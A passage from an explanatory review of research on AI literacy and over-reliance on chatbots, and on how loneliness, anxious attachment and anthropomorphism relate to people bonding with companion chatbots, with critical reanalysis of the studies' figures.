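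For writing assistants, the rise was only from 27% to 35%, and after adjusting for demographics it could easily be due to chance. But with the original paper's control variables, less AI-literate people used writing assistants significantly more often. Inouzhe Valdes therefore treats the effect as weaker and less stable rather than zero.

For each of the other four tools, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it, so careless answers would inflate apparent use of those tools most. The survey's examples may also have affected the results, because they included Canva and Headspace, which a knowledgeable person might use without thinking of them as AI.

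Results on trust itself are mixed. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review of research on teaching and trust, cites one study in which general digital literacy raised trust in medical AI while AI literacy lowered it, and another that surveyed people in the United States, Spain and Chile twice and found no direct effect of AI literacy on trust in AI-generated news. The review suggests a curve in which novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge trust it most appropriately, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. This could explain some of the conflicting results, because the relationship a study found would depend on how much its participants knew. The curve doesn't fit Tully and colleagues' results well, since their least knowledgeable participants were usually more willing to use AI.

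### People who say they understand AI

Many studies ask people how well they understand AI instead of testing them. Their answers reflect confidence as well as knowledge, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, describe self-ratings and test scores as misaligned. The choice of measure can change how literacy appears to affect reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational assistants, people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on the assistant, even though they trusted its competence less. The researchers suggest that their literacy measure may partly reflect confidence, which would help explain why their result differs from what Tully and colleagues found with objective tests.

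*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people who rate themselves as AI-literate can judge their own performance with AI. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They got about 13 right, roughly three more than a comparison group without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. Those who claimed more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study of 452 people, which paid participants for accurate self-assessment, replicated the results.

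This result doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges of their work. Participants filled in the 31-item literacy questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought the session had gone well may have rated their knowledge of AI higher. Overconfident people also tend to overrate both their scores and their expertise. An objective test of AI knowledge before the problems would help separate these explanations.

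The chatbot's style may add to this overconfidence, because readers can easily mistake following a fluent explanation for checking it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses research in which longer, more elaborate explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People who rate their knowledge of AI higher sometimes rely on it less. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than those who were "extremely familiar" to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation (cited in Puppart and Aru, 2025, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). Clinicians who call themselves extremely familiar with machine learning may really know more about it, whereas in a general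 sample the same answer may mostly reflect enthusiasm.

### Whether teaching protects users

Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI and didn't teach them anything, so their data can't show that teaching people about AI would protect them. Wanting AI less is also different from using it well, since someone who ignores all advice avoids the bad but also loses the good. Teaching that protects users should make them warier where the system is likely to be wrong and leave them about as willing to use it where it is likely to be right.

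Puppart and Aru tested this with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. The pupils solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Beforehand, 19 of them read a roughly four-minute text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 read only a general introduction. The fuller text made no significant difference to how often pupils accepted wrong advice, but nearly doubled how often they rejected correct advice, from 19% to 37%.

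In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop that included practice in judging and revising prompts. Two days later the pupils worked on science problems with a chatbot, and for each problem they could accept a suggested prompt or write their own. Half the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

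Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without degrees either a short animation or a set of images about ChatGPT and health, while a control group saw neither (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, 2025). The researchers then asked participants how likely they were to put various health questions to ChatGPT. These ranged from fairly safe ones, such as learning about a condition, to riskier ones, such as asking whether symptoms called for a doctor.

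| Trial | Where relying on the system made sense | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Accepted correct advice: 63% taught, 81% untaught | Accepted wrong advice: 49% taught, 56% untaught |
| Clerc and colleagues | Accepted a complete prompt: 74% taught, 79% untaught | Accepted an incomplete prompt: 52% taught, 67% untaught |
| Ayre and colleagues (animation) | Would ask a safer question, out of 5: 3.94 taught, 3.89 untaught | Would ask a riskier question, out of 5: 2.42 taught, 3.12 untaught |

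The Estonian text seems to have made pupils warier in general, without helping them to spot errors. How much that costs depends on how often the system is right. If it is right with probability p, the chance of a wrong decision about its advice is

p × (share of correct advice rejected) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice accepted)

With half the advice wrong, as in the trial, this comes to 43% for the taught pupils and 38% for the others. If the advice were right 90% of the time and pupils behaved the same way, the figures would be 38% and 23%. If these estimates were exact, the text would have helped only with a system that was right less than about 29% of the time. But with 36 pupils, the estimates are very rough. The text's true effect on accepting wrong advice could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13.

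Other attempts to encourage scepticism have had similar trouble. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that grew less reliable over time. Urging people to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. But Puppart and Aru cite a study by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, and one by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short warning about unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments of this kind used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already know. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) also reports that tutorials can reduce over-reliance, but that the effects vary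 with the task and the user.

The French workshop did better, probably because pupils practised what they would need to do. Among those who accepted an incomplete prompt, 59% of the taught pupils asked follow-up questions, compared with 28% of the others. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Their stated trust in AI barely changed, so a survey of attitudes before and after would have missed most of what the workshop achieved. No questionnaire score, including trust, predicted how pupils behaved.

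The design leaves room for doubt because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Taught pupils seemed better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Australian trial, which randomly assigned 592 people, gives the strongest evidence that teaching can make people selective about what they ask ChatGPT. The animation raised knowledge of ChatGPT from 3.1 to 4.1 out of 5 and lowered trust in it from 3.2 to 2.6, but didn't discourage people from asking the safer questions. However, the animation taught the same distinction between safer and riskier questions that the trial then tested, and applying that distinction is easier than spotting an error in a confident answer. The trial also measured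 intentions, which people don't always act on. About 100 participants had limited health literacy. There was no sign that the teaching did less to steer them away from risky questions, but with a group that small, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

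## Loneliness and having few people to turn to

Research on loneliness is more directly relevant to attachment than research on AI literacy, because many loneliness studies recruit people who already use chatbots for company.

Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants, while isolation is the circumstance of having few contacts or poor ones. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) draw the same distinction in *Chatbot Companionship*. A widower with one devoted sister may be isolated but not feel lonely, and a student who isn't isolated may still feel lonely in a crowded hall of residence.

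The claim that chatbots appeal to lonely people could mean that lonely people are more likely to seek them out, that they bond with them more strongly, or that using chatbots changes how lonely they are. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, lonely people might try chatbots more often than other people do, but find them disappointing and leave. Researchers can't tell from a single survey whether loneliness led to chatbot use (selection) or resulted from it (an effect).

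### Following the same people for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to separate the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness by surveying the same adults up to four times, four months apart. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the 2,149 participants lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and 979 completed all four surveys. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, such as for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

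Repeated surveys help because a cause has to come before its effect. In the simplest version of the method, with one survey in January and the next in May, a researcher fits two equations:

use in May = a × use in January + b × loneliness in January

loneliness in May = c × loneliness in January + d × use in January

If b is positive, people who were lonelier in January used chatbots more in May than expected from their earlier use, which is selection. If d is positive, people who used chatbots more in January were lonelier in May than expected from their earlier loneliness, as would happen if chatbot use increased loneliness.

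Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months. Isolation predicted more social use of chatbots four months later, and more use predicted more isolation later. The second was a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

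Selection is the firmer result because it appeared with both measures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* explains the difference by suggesting that emotional isolation shifts from month to month, while a general sense of being connected to others is more like a stable trait. Such a trait is unlikely to change much in four months, whether because of a chatbot or anything else. Still, Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected at the next survey. If chatbots also reduce connection, their effect is probably smaller than that of a breakup.

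The single question may also have produced a false effect. Two people might both tick "somewhat isolated" in January, though one is lonelier and talks to a chatbot for that reason. That person may well report more isolation than the other in May, even if the chatbot did nothing. Adjusting for the January answers can't remove a difference those answers didn't capture, and a single question misses more of these differences than a longer questionnaire does.

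A third factor could also have increased both chatbot use and loneliness. Folk and Dunn asked about house moves, breakups, new relationships and new babies, and none of these preceded a rise in chatbot use. But those questions would not have detected an episode of depression. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

### Experiments on what chatbots do to loneliness

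Short experiments that randomly assign people to use a chatbot avoid the problem of selection, and they have mostly found that chatbots relieve loneliness. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, companion chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a person did in experiments by De Freitas, who argues that such chatbots can become true attachment figures. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, cite the same research as showing a comparable benefit over a week of use.

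Elizabeth Dunn's earlier work also found that people feel connection and rapport right after talking to a chatbot. According to the Association for Psychological Science, a 2026 experiment by Li, Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with a randomly chosen fellow student, or write in a journal. But loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

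The journal is a useful comparison because people may feel better simply from putting their troubles into words. Without it, the students' improvement might have been credited to the chatbot's company. The experiments still give conflicting results on whether a chatbot can match a person, perhaps because the human partners offered different things. A fellow student is more likely to become a friend than a stranger met once for a study.

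Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, while others received a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

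Across the conditions, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain both.

The trial is better suited to comparing one condition with another. Participants who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who used text. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could discuss anything. Their lower dependence doesn't fit well with the idea that intimate conversation makes people dependent, although answering an assigned question about gratitude differs from choosing to confide in a chatbot.

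Even these comparisons are less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long people talked, which the version itself affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time therefore tends to match a fairly keen text user with a more typical voice user, so some of the difference may come from the person rather than the version.

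The most worrying result was that participants who spent more time with the chatbot finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants decided how long to talk, so selection is possible here too, because someone having a bad month may have talked for longer. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

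People who scored high on emotional dependence at the first measurement, after a week of use, tended to score high at the end (β = 0.76). In exploratory analyses, participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent, and those with a stronger general tendency towards emotional attachment tended to be lonelier. Trust may partly result from the bond, so it is a doubtful sign of who was vulnerable at the start. The average dependence score at the first measurement was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the study had few dependent people to learn from.

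Almost three-quarters of the trial's participants had never used a companion chatbot. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* adds that ChatGPT isn't tuned to give emotional support and that the trial did not select people for severe loneliness. A lonely person who has chosen a companion chatbot and talks to it for two hours a night might respond differently.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16).

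In this study, which was not about companionship, 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the assistant. A user like Denise, the invented letting agent whose assistant drafts her letters, could therefore become a little lonelier because she no longer asks a colleague to look them over, even though she feels nothing for the assistant.

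The effect is small, and participants knew what they had given up, so some may have reported the benefits they expected from a break. This is still the best evidence here that ordinary use can affect loneliness, because the people who abstained for two weeks were chosen at random.

### People who use chatbots for company

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. *Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the study. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), 244 of the users also donated their chat transcripts. The figures below come from the 2025 manuscript, which analyses chats from 237 people.

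The researchers looked for signs of companionship use in the main reason people chose for using the chatbots, the words they used to describe the relationship, and their conversations. They also asked about the size of each person's network of close friends and family. A negative number in the table's third column means that people with smaller networks showed more companionship use, and one in the last column means that companionship use went with lower well-being.

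| Sign of companionship use | How common it was | Link with network size | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it as the main reason for use | 11.8% of users | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| Described the chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of users | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.32 |
| Had companionship conversations | 92.9% of donors had at least one | 0.00 | −0.27 |

*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* attributes these same percentages to a study of students, but the participants were adult users of a platform built for role play. The percentages are also weaker evidence that people misreport their own behaviour than they first seemed. The 92.9% includes anyone who had at least one companionship conversation, whereas the 11.8% includes only those who named companionship as their main reason for using it.

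Isolation only weakly predicted who used the chatbots for company. Users whose social network was one standard deviation smaller than average were about 3 percentage points more likely to give companionship as their main reason. People with smaller networks were also slightly more willing to share personal matters with the chatbot, but they did not use it more intensively. Being single was only weakly correlated with network size (−0.11), and single users were a little less likely than others to use the chatbots mainly for company.

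People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being on average, but at a given intensity of use, those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being. This held for every indicator of companionship the researchers used. Among people who came mainly for company, those more willing to confide in the chatbots also reported lower well-being. Psychologists usually find the opposite when people confide in each other.

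Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may seek companionship from chatbots and then confide more in them. This is plausible because, of the conversations in which users revealed the most, about 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People who tell a chatbot they want to die probably already felt terrible before the conversation. The disclosure result also disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship.

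The Stanford team surveyed Character.AI users again after an average of 12 months (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Of 1,182 people, 439 answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using the platform. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and later disclosed more and used the chatbots more for company. Using the chatbots mainly for companionship at the start did not predict who would continue.

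How much people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. There were indirect links, but they were tiny, at −0.02 or −0.03. People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and those who were more engaged at that point reported less time with other people and lower well-being. The second survey measured engagement, time with other people and well-being together, so it can't show which came first. Someone who had withdrawn from friends that spring and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same result as someone whose chatbot use had crowded out time with friends.

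Evidence from Reddit posts is also mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) found that after people began using companions, they wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but their posts also expressed more grief and focused more on relationships. Some of these people may have been getting worse, and some may have become more willing to write about how they felt.

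### Whether lonely users form stronger bonds

Ciriello and colleagues surveyed 277 active users of AI companions to test whether the loneliest users report the most closeness, as would be expected if loneliness made people bond more strongly with chatbots. They measured intimacy, meaning that a user shares feelings and senses a caring response, and accounted for how people usually approach close relationships.

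Loneliness was linked to less reported intimacy with an AI companion among securely attached users, who are comfortable with closeness. It was linked to more among avoidant users, who normally keep others at a distance, and ambivalent users, who swing between wanting closeness and pulling away. The pattern for anxious users was mixed. Older users reported more intimacy even when they weren't especially lonely.

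Ciriello and colleagues suggest that a companion appeals to avoidant and ambivalent people because they can control how close it gets. It makes no demands, and they can close the app without hurting anyone. Secure users, they suggest, treat the companion as an extra and look to people for real closeness.

Another possible explanation for the secure users' result is that closeness to a companion relieves loneliness in people who are good at close relationships, so those who feel closest to it are the least lonely. One survey can't separate this from the researchers' account, in which loneliness comes first. The survey also left out anyone who had already given up on a companion. With 277 people and several personality patterns, its estimates are likely to be rough.

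Even so, the survey offers a good reason why other studies might find no overall link between loneliness and the strength of a bond. If loneliness draws some users closer to a companion and pushes others away, the average effect can be near zero.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. They found different types of user, which also makes a single rule about chatbot use and loneliness unlikely. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Their statistical model explained about half of the differences in loneliness, using factors such as neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), the size of a person's social network and problematic use of the chatbot.

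Liu and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the participants into groups with similar answers about use, loneliness and problematic use. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, list the seven types that resulted:

- disengaged light users
- well-adjusted moderate users
- AI-wary light users
- lonely moderate users
- fulfilled dependent users
- lonely light users
- socially challenged frequent users

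A company that tried to find dependent users by asking about loneliness would miss the fulfilled dependent users, who depended on a chatbot despite having satisfying social lives. It would also worry needlessly about the lonely light users, who used one comparatively little. These types are only a convenient summary, however, because this kind of algorithm divides people into groups even when the differences between them are gradual, and another sample might well produce different groups.

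Sahandi and Banks reanalysed answers from 467 people who talked to AI for social purposes, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT as their companion. They found five profiles that fell roughly along a gradual scale, from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds were much more likely to feel that their need for care and belonging was being met, but loneliness differed only slightly between the profiles.

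The strong result is partly built in, because people who describe an intimate bond with an AI will tend to say that the relationship provides care and closeness. The weak result is more informative because it means that attachment is a poor predictor of loneliness. Loneliness may bring people to a chatbot without determining how fond of it they become.

### Whether companions widen social inequality

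In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that AI companions could deepen social inequality. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they argue that people with strong families and friendships gain a little from a companion because they use it to supplement those relationships, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. Isolated people use it in place of human contact, so they get less practice with other people and may slowly lose social skills, which makes human company harder to find.

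Research on the early internet offers a precedent. In 2002, the psychologist Robert Kraut, who also co-wrote the Character.AI studies, and his colleagues reported that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. They called this a "rich get richer" pattern. Unlike chatbot users, though, early internet users were mostly talking to other people.

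Some evidence supports the part of the argument about well-connected people. In another 2026 experiment from Dunn's group, participants thought of a hard conversation they needed to have. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who practised it with AI were more likely to later have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. Only people who have someone to talk to can benefit in this way.

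The evidence that isolated people suffer more is weaker. In the Character.AI survey, companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whatever the size of a person's social network. A statistical comparison favoured no difference over a difference by about 6.5 to 1. Only about 130 participants used Character.AI mainly for companionship, so a modest difference is still possible.

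For intensive use in general, the manuscript's results even tend in the opposite direction. Each extra standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.36 more well-being among people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) and 0.14 more among people with large ones. This is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's summary, which links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The data are consistent with both readings but don't establish a cause.

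Companions could still widen the well-being gap if they harmed everyone equally but isolated people used them more. In the Character.AI data, users whose networks are one standard deviation below average are about 6 percentage points more likely to come mainly for company than those one standard deviation above. If companionship use caused the full 0.48 drop in well-being, it would add about 0.03 (0.06 × 0.48) to the difference between the two groups. The difference associated with network size is about 0.98, so companions would widen it by roughly 3%.

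This estimate covers only people already on the platform. If isolated people are also much more likely to sign up, the true figure is higher. An average can also hide serious harm to a few users. But on these numbers, having few friends matters far more to well-being than using an AI companion does.

Defenders of companions can also reply that the argument makes the wrong comparison, because an isolated person may not be choosing between a chatbot and a friend. Dunn, whose own study suggests that chatbots may make people lonelier, compares them to potato chips, which are poor nourishment but worth eating if there is nothing else. In the study of Replika users in which 90% reported loneliness, 30 of the 1,006 students volunteered that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. They were current users describing their own experience, with no comparison group, so the study can't show how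 many would have recovered anyway. If even some of them are right, though, a rule that kept isolated people away from companions could do great harm.

How far the reply succeeds depends on what isolated people would otherwise do. In Li and colleagues' experiment, writing in a journal reduced loneliness as much as the chatbot did, and almost anyone can keep a journal. But the students wrote because a researcher asked them to, and a lonely person at home may find it much easier to start a conversation with a chatbot than to start writing. Dunn says that researchers still don't know whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

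## Distress, anxious attachment and seeing the machine as a person

Loneliness is one of the feelings that might lead people to bond with a chatbot. Researchers have also studied distress, depression and several forms of anxiety. Some of these are passing states, while others are disorders or lasting traits.

Distress is a state. The DASS-21, a common questionnaire for it, covers the past week, and a person's score can drop sharply after an exam or a court date. Depression is a disorder that clinicians diagnose from symptoms lasting at least two weeks, and a questionnaire can only identify people who probably have it. Attachment anxiety and neuroticism are traits, which usually change slowly. Social anxiety, the fear of being judged by others, ranges from ordinary shyness to a disorder that keeps people at home.

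If people bond with chatbots because of a lasting trait, the same people are at risk year after year, but if they bond because of distress, almost anyone could be at risk in a bad month. The questionnaires don't separate the two cleanly. Denise, the invented letting agent, installed a companion chatbot after her divorce. In the week her husband left, she would have scored high on distress. She would probably also have agreed more than usual that she worries about being abandoned, although that statement is meant to measure a lasting trait.

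### Attachment style among ChatGPT users

Adult attachment questionnaires usually give people one score for anxiety and another for avoidance, the habit of keeping others at a distance. Securely attached people score low on both.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, compared these scores with what 168 people aged 18 to 25 thought of ChatGPT. All had used it at least ten times in the previous two weeks. The coefficients below control for age, gender and how often they used it.

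| What participants rated | Attachment anxiety | Attachment avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement: feeling understood, relief, ease of sharing struggles | 0.43 | 0.01 (could be chance) |
| Trust that ChatGPT gives accurate information | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Changes in how they write, learn and communicate | 0.19 | 0.03 (could be chance) |
| Feeling more capable and efficient | 0.13 | −0.17 |
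| Worry about relying on it too heavily | 0.18 (could be chance) | 0.02 (could be chance) |

Anxiety is linked about as strongly to trust as to emotional engagement, although the reported figures of 0.27 for trust and 0.43 for engagement make the link with trust look much weaker. Wang and colleagues call these figures standardised, but the margins of error implied by their test statistics vary too much for that to be right. Partial correlations (correlations with the other factors held constant) calculated from the same statistics are 0.33 for trust and 0.36 for engagement. The trust result is more surprising, because a person who craves reassurance has an obvious reason to value a patient listener but no obvious reason to think it gets its facts right.

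The trust measure was a single statement, so it can't show whether anxious users trust ChatGPT on every subject or mainly on the ones they care about. A habit of agreeing with statements could also have produced some of these results. For five of the six anxiety statements, agreement means more anxiety, whereas the avoidance scale is evenly balanced. Habitual agreement would therefore strengthen every link with anxiety and mostly cancel out for avoidance, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

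The chat logs are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on how people answer surveys. Wang and colleagues analysed 19,930 short messages from 105 of the participants. People who were more anxious used more emotional words (r = 0.31), which raises the separate problem of inferring traits from messages. But they did not send more messages (r = 0.05) or write more in total, so a company could not identify anxiously attached users by counting messages.

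The researchers read 100 messages from ten highly anxious users and 100 from ten highly avoidant ones. Most were about homework or technical help, which made up 59% of the anxious group's messages and 77% of the avoidant group's. Self-expression made up 13% of the anxious group's messages and 7% of the avoidant group's. The anxious group's included "Can you please love me?", while the examples from the avoidant group were mostly playful, such as a request for a list of hobbies. With only ten people in each group, one or two could account for the difference.

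Wang and colleagues emphasize that anxious users felt closer to ChatGPT and trusted it more, but were not significantly more worried about depending on it (last row of the table). That would be a bad combination, but the finding is uncertain. The estimate for worry is so imprecise that the true link with anxiety could be anywhere from about zero to nearly as large as the one for engagement. The paper also lists the worry statement as reverse-scored, so it is unclear whether a positive figure means more worry or less.

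### Why anxious people don't always trust AI more

In Wu, Liew and Dorahy's *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* (2025), attachment anxiety was unrelated to trust (r = −0.02). The participants were 239 American adults who had never used AI for counselling and had just read a short article about it. People with more attachment anxiety were slightly more willing to try AI counselling, but only after statistical adjustment (the unadjusted correlation was 0.06).

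Wu and colleagues emphasise the adjustment for age and gender, but at the same step they also added avoidance to the model, which correlated 0.67 with anxiety. By the formula for two traits given earlier, adjusting for avoidance alone would raise the figure from 0.06 to about 0.16. The result therefore mostly compares anxious people with others who are just as avoidant but less anxious, and it doesn't mean that anxious people in general are keener on AI counselling.

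Wu and colleagues had expected anxious people to be less willing because Gillath and colleagues had found that people with more attachment anxiety trusted AI less. Gillath's team also made some participants feel more anxious about relationships, which lowered their trust, and made others feel more secure, which raised it. This is better evidence of cause than a survey. But the research was about AI in general, with examples such as diagnostic apps, matchmaking services and self-driving cars, and a self-driving car doesn't reassure someone who fears rejection.

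The studies also recruited people at different stages of use. Wu and colleagues asked people to imagine using a system, while Wang and colleagues recruited only regular users. Anxious people may begin with no special trust in a chatbot and come to trust it after many patient replies. Or anxious people who distrusted ChatGPT may never have become regular users, and so would be missing from Wang and colleagues' sample. A study that followed people from their first week of use could distinguish between these explanations.

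### From anxiety to a bond to problematic use

Several researchers have proposed a chain of causes leading from anxiety to harmful overuse. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Heng and Zhang start with the anxious person's need for reassurance. The person bonds with a chatbot because it is always available and never rejects anyone. Being without it then becomes upsetting, and the person keeps using it to avoid that feeling, even when the habit causes trouble elsewhere.

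They tested this with a survey of 504 Chinese users of conversational AI, whose average age was 22. This is the survey mentioned earlier, where people rated the statement "I think AI is alive." Participants also answered questions about attachment anxiety, their emotional bond with the AI and problematic use, such as trying to cut down and failing. The average score for problematic use was low, at 2.1 out of 5.

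In their mediation analysis, the link between anxiety and problematic use adds up like this:

total link = direct link + (anxiety's link with the bond × the bond's link with problematic use)

For a person with an average tendency to see AI as humanlike, the numbers are

0.260 = 0.089 + (0.445 × 0.384)

so about two-thirds of the link runs through the bond. Heng and Zhang give the share as 38.7%, which doesn't fit the coefficients in their own table.

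Attachment anxiety was much more strongly linked to problematic use, and to a bond with the AI, among people who tended to see AI as humanlike. Among people one standard deviation below average on this tendency, each extra point of attachment anxiety went with 0.10 more points of problematic use. Among people one standard deviation above average, the figure was 0.42. For the bond, measured on a seven-point scale, the figures were 0.24 and 0.65. Anxious people who thought of the AI as a mere program still tended to feel some bond, but a weaker one.

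None of this shows that anxiety comes first. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, and a correlation is the same in both directions. The three published correlations are 0.50 between anxiety and the bond, 0.48 between anxiety and problematic use, and 0.80 between the bond and problematic use. Running the mediation arithmetic on them in different orders gives these results:

| Assumed order | Share of the link that runs through the middle step |
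|---|---|
| Anxiety → bond → problematic use | 79% |
| Anxiety → problematic use → bond | 68% |
| Problematic use → bond → anxiety | 57% |

(The first figure is higher than two-thirds because this simpler calculation leaves out anthropomorphism, age, gender and education.)

Every order produces a substantial "mediated" share, including the reverse order. The reverse order is also possible, since someone who stays up half the night with a chatbot may neglect a partner and then have good reason to fear being left. A more elaborate statistical test on the same survey would not show which order is right, because the survey contains no information about timing.

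The correlation of 0.80 means that the bond and problematic use share 64% of their variation, which is a lot for a supposed cause and its effect. Both questionnaires may partly measure how involved a person is with AI.

*People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a survey by Hu, Mao and Kim of 516 Chinese users of conversational AI, including voice assistants such as Siri. The researchers proposed that social anxiety leads to loneliness, loneliness to rumination (going over the same bad experiences repeatedly), and rumination to problematic use. The data fitted this model, and the link between social anxiety and problematic use was stronger among people who thought the AI had a mind of its own.

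The two teams proposed different intermediate steps, and both chains fitted the data, as one would expect if the same people tend to be anxious, lonely and brooding, whichever problem came first. Folk and Dunn's year-long surveys, in which isolation and chatbot use each predicted the other, also give reason to doubt that the chain runs in only one direction.

Neuroticism overlaps with all these forms of anxiety. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes Huang and Lan's study of 103 users of Chinese companion apps such as Xingye. More neurotic users felt more intimacy with the chatbot, and some users said in interviews that they valued its predictability. One said, "He's always there, no matter what mood I'm in." But average intimacy was fairly low, and many users complained that the chatbot's language was stiff or repetitive.

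People who were more open to new experiences also reported more intimacy. They tended to treat the conversation as a kind of play and didn't need the chatbot to be real, so a strong bond doesn't always mean something is wrong. But the intimacy score combined trust, attachment, self-disclosure, rapport and addiction, so curious users and neurotic users could have reached similar totals by scoring high on different components.

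### Changing how human the machine seems

Anthropomorphism is the easiest part of the chain to test by experiment, because researchers can change how a chatbot is described or how it behaves, but they can't assign people a fear of rejection.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, asked people at fairs, shops and a museum to talk to a Replika character called Jackie for 15 minutes. Beforehand, half of the 46 participants read that Jackie reflects and has a deep mind and emotions, while the others read that Jackie draws on a database and has no mind or emotion behind its warm manner. After the conversation, all participants rated how good a companion Jackie could be.

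People who had read about a mind rated Jackie higher on the potential to connect and feel in step with someone, but not as a source of inspiration or personal growth. The paper reports a connection difference of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, though its other statistics fit a gap about twice that size. Both groups were sceptical, with average connection ratings well below the middle of the scale.

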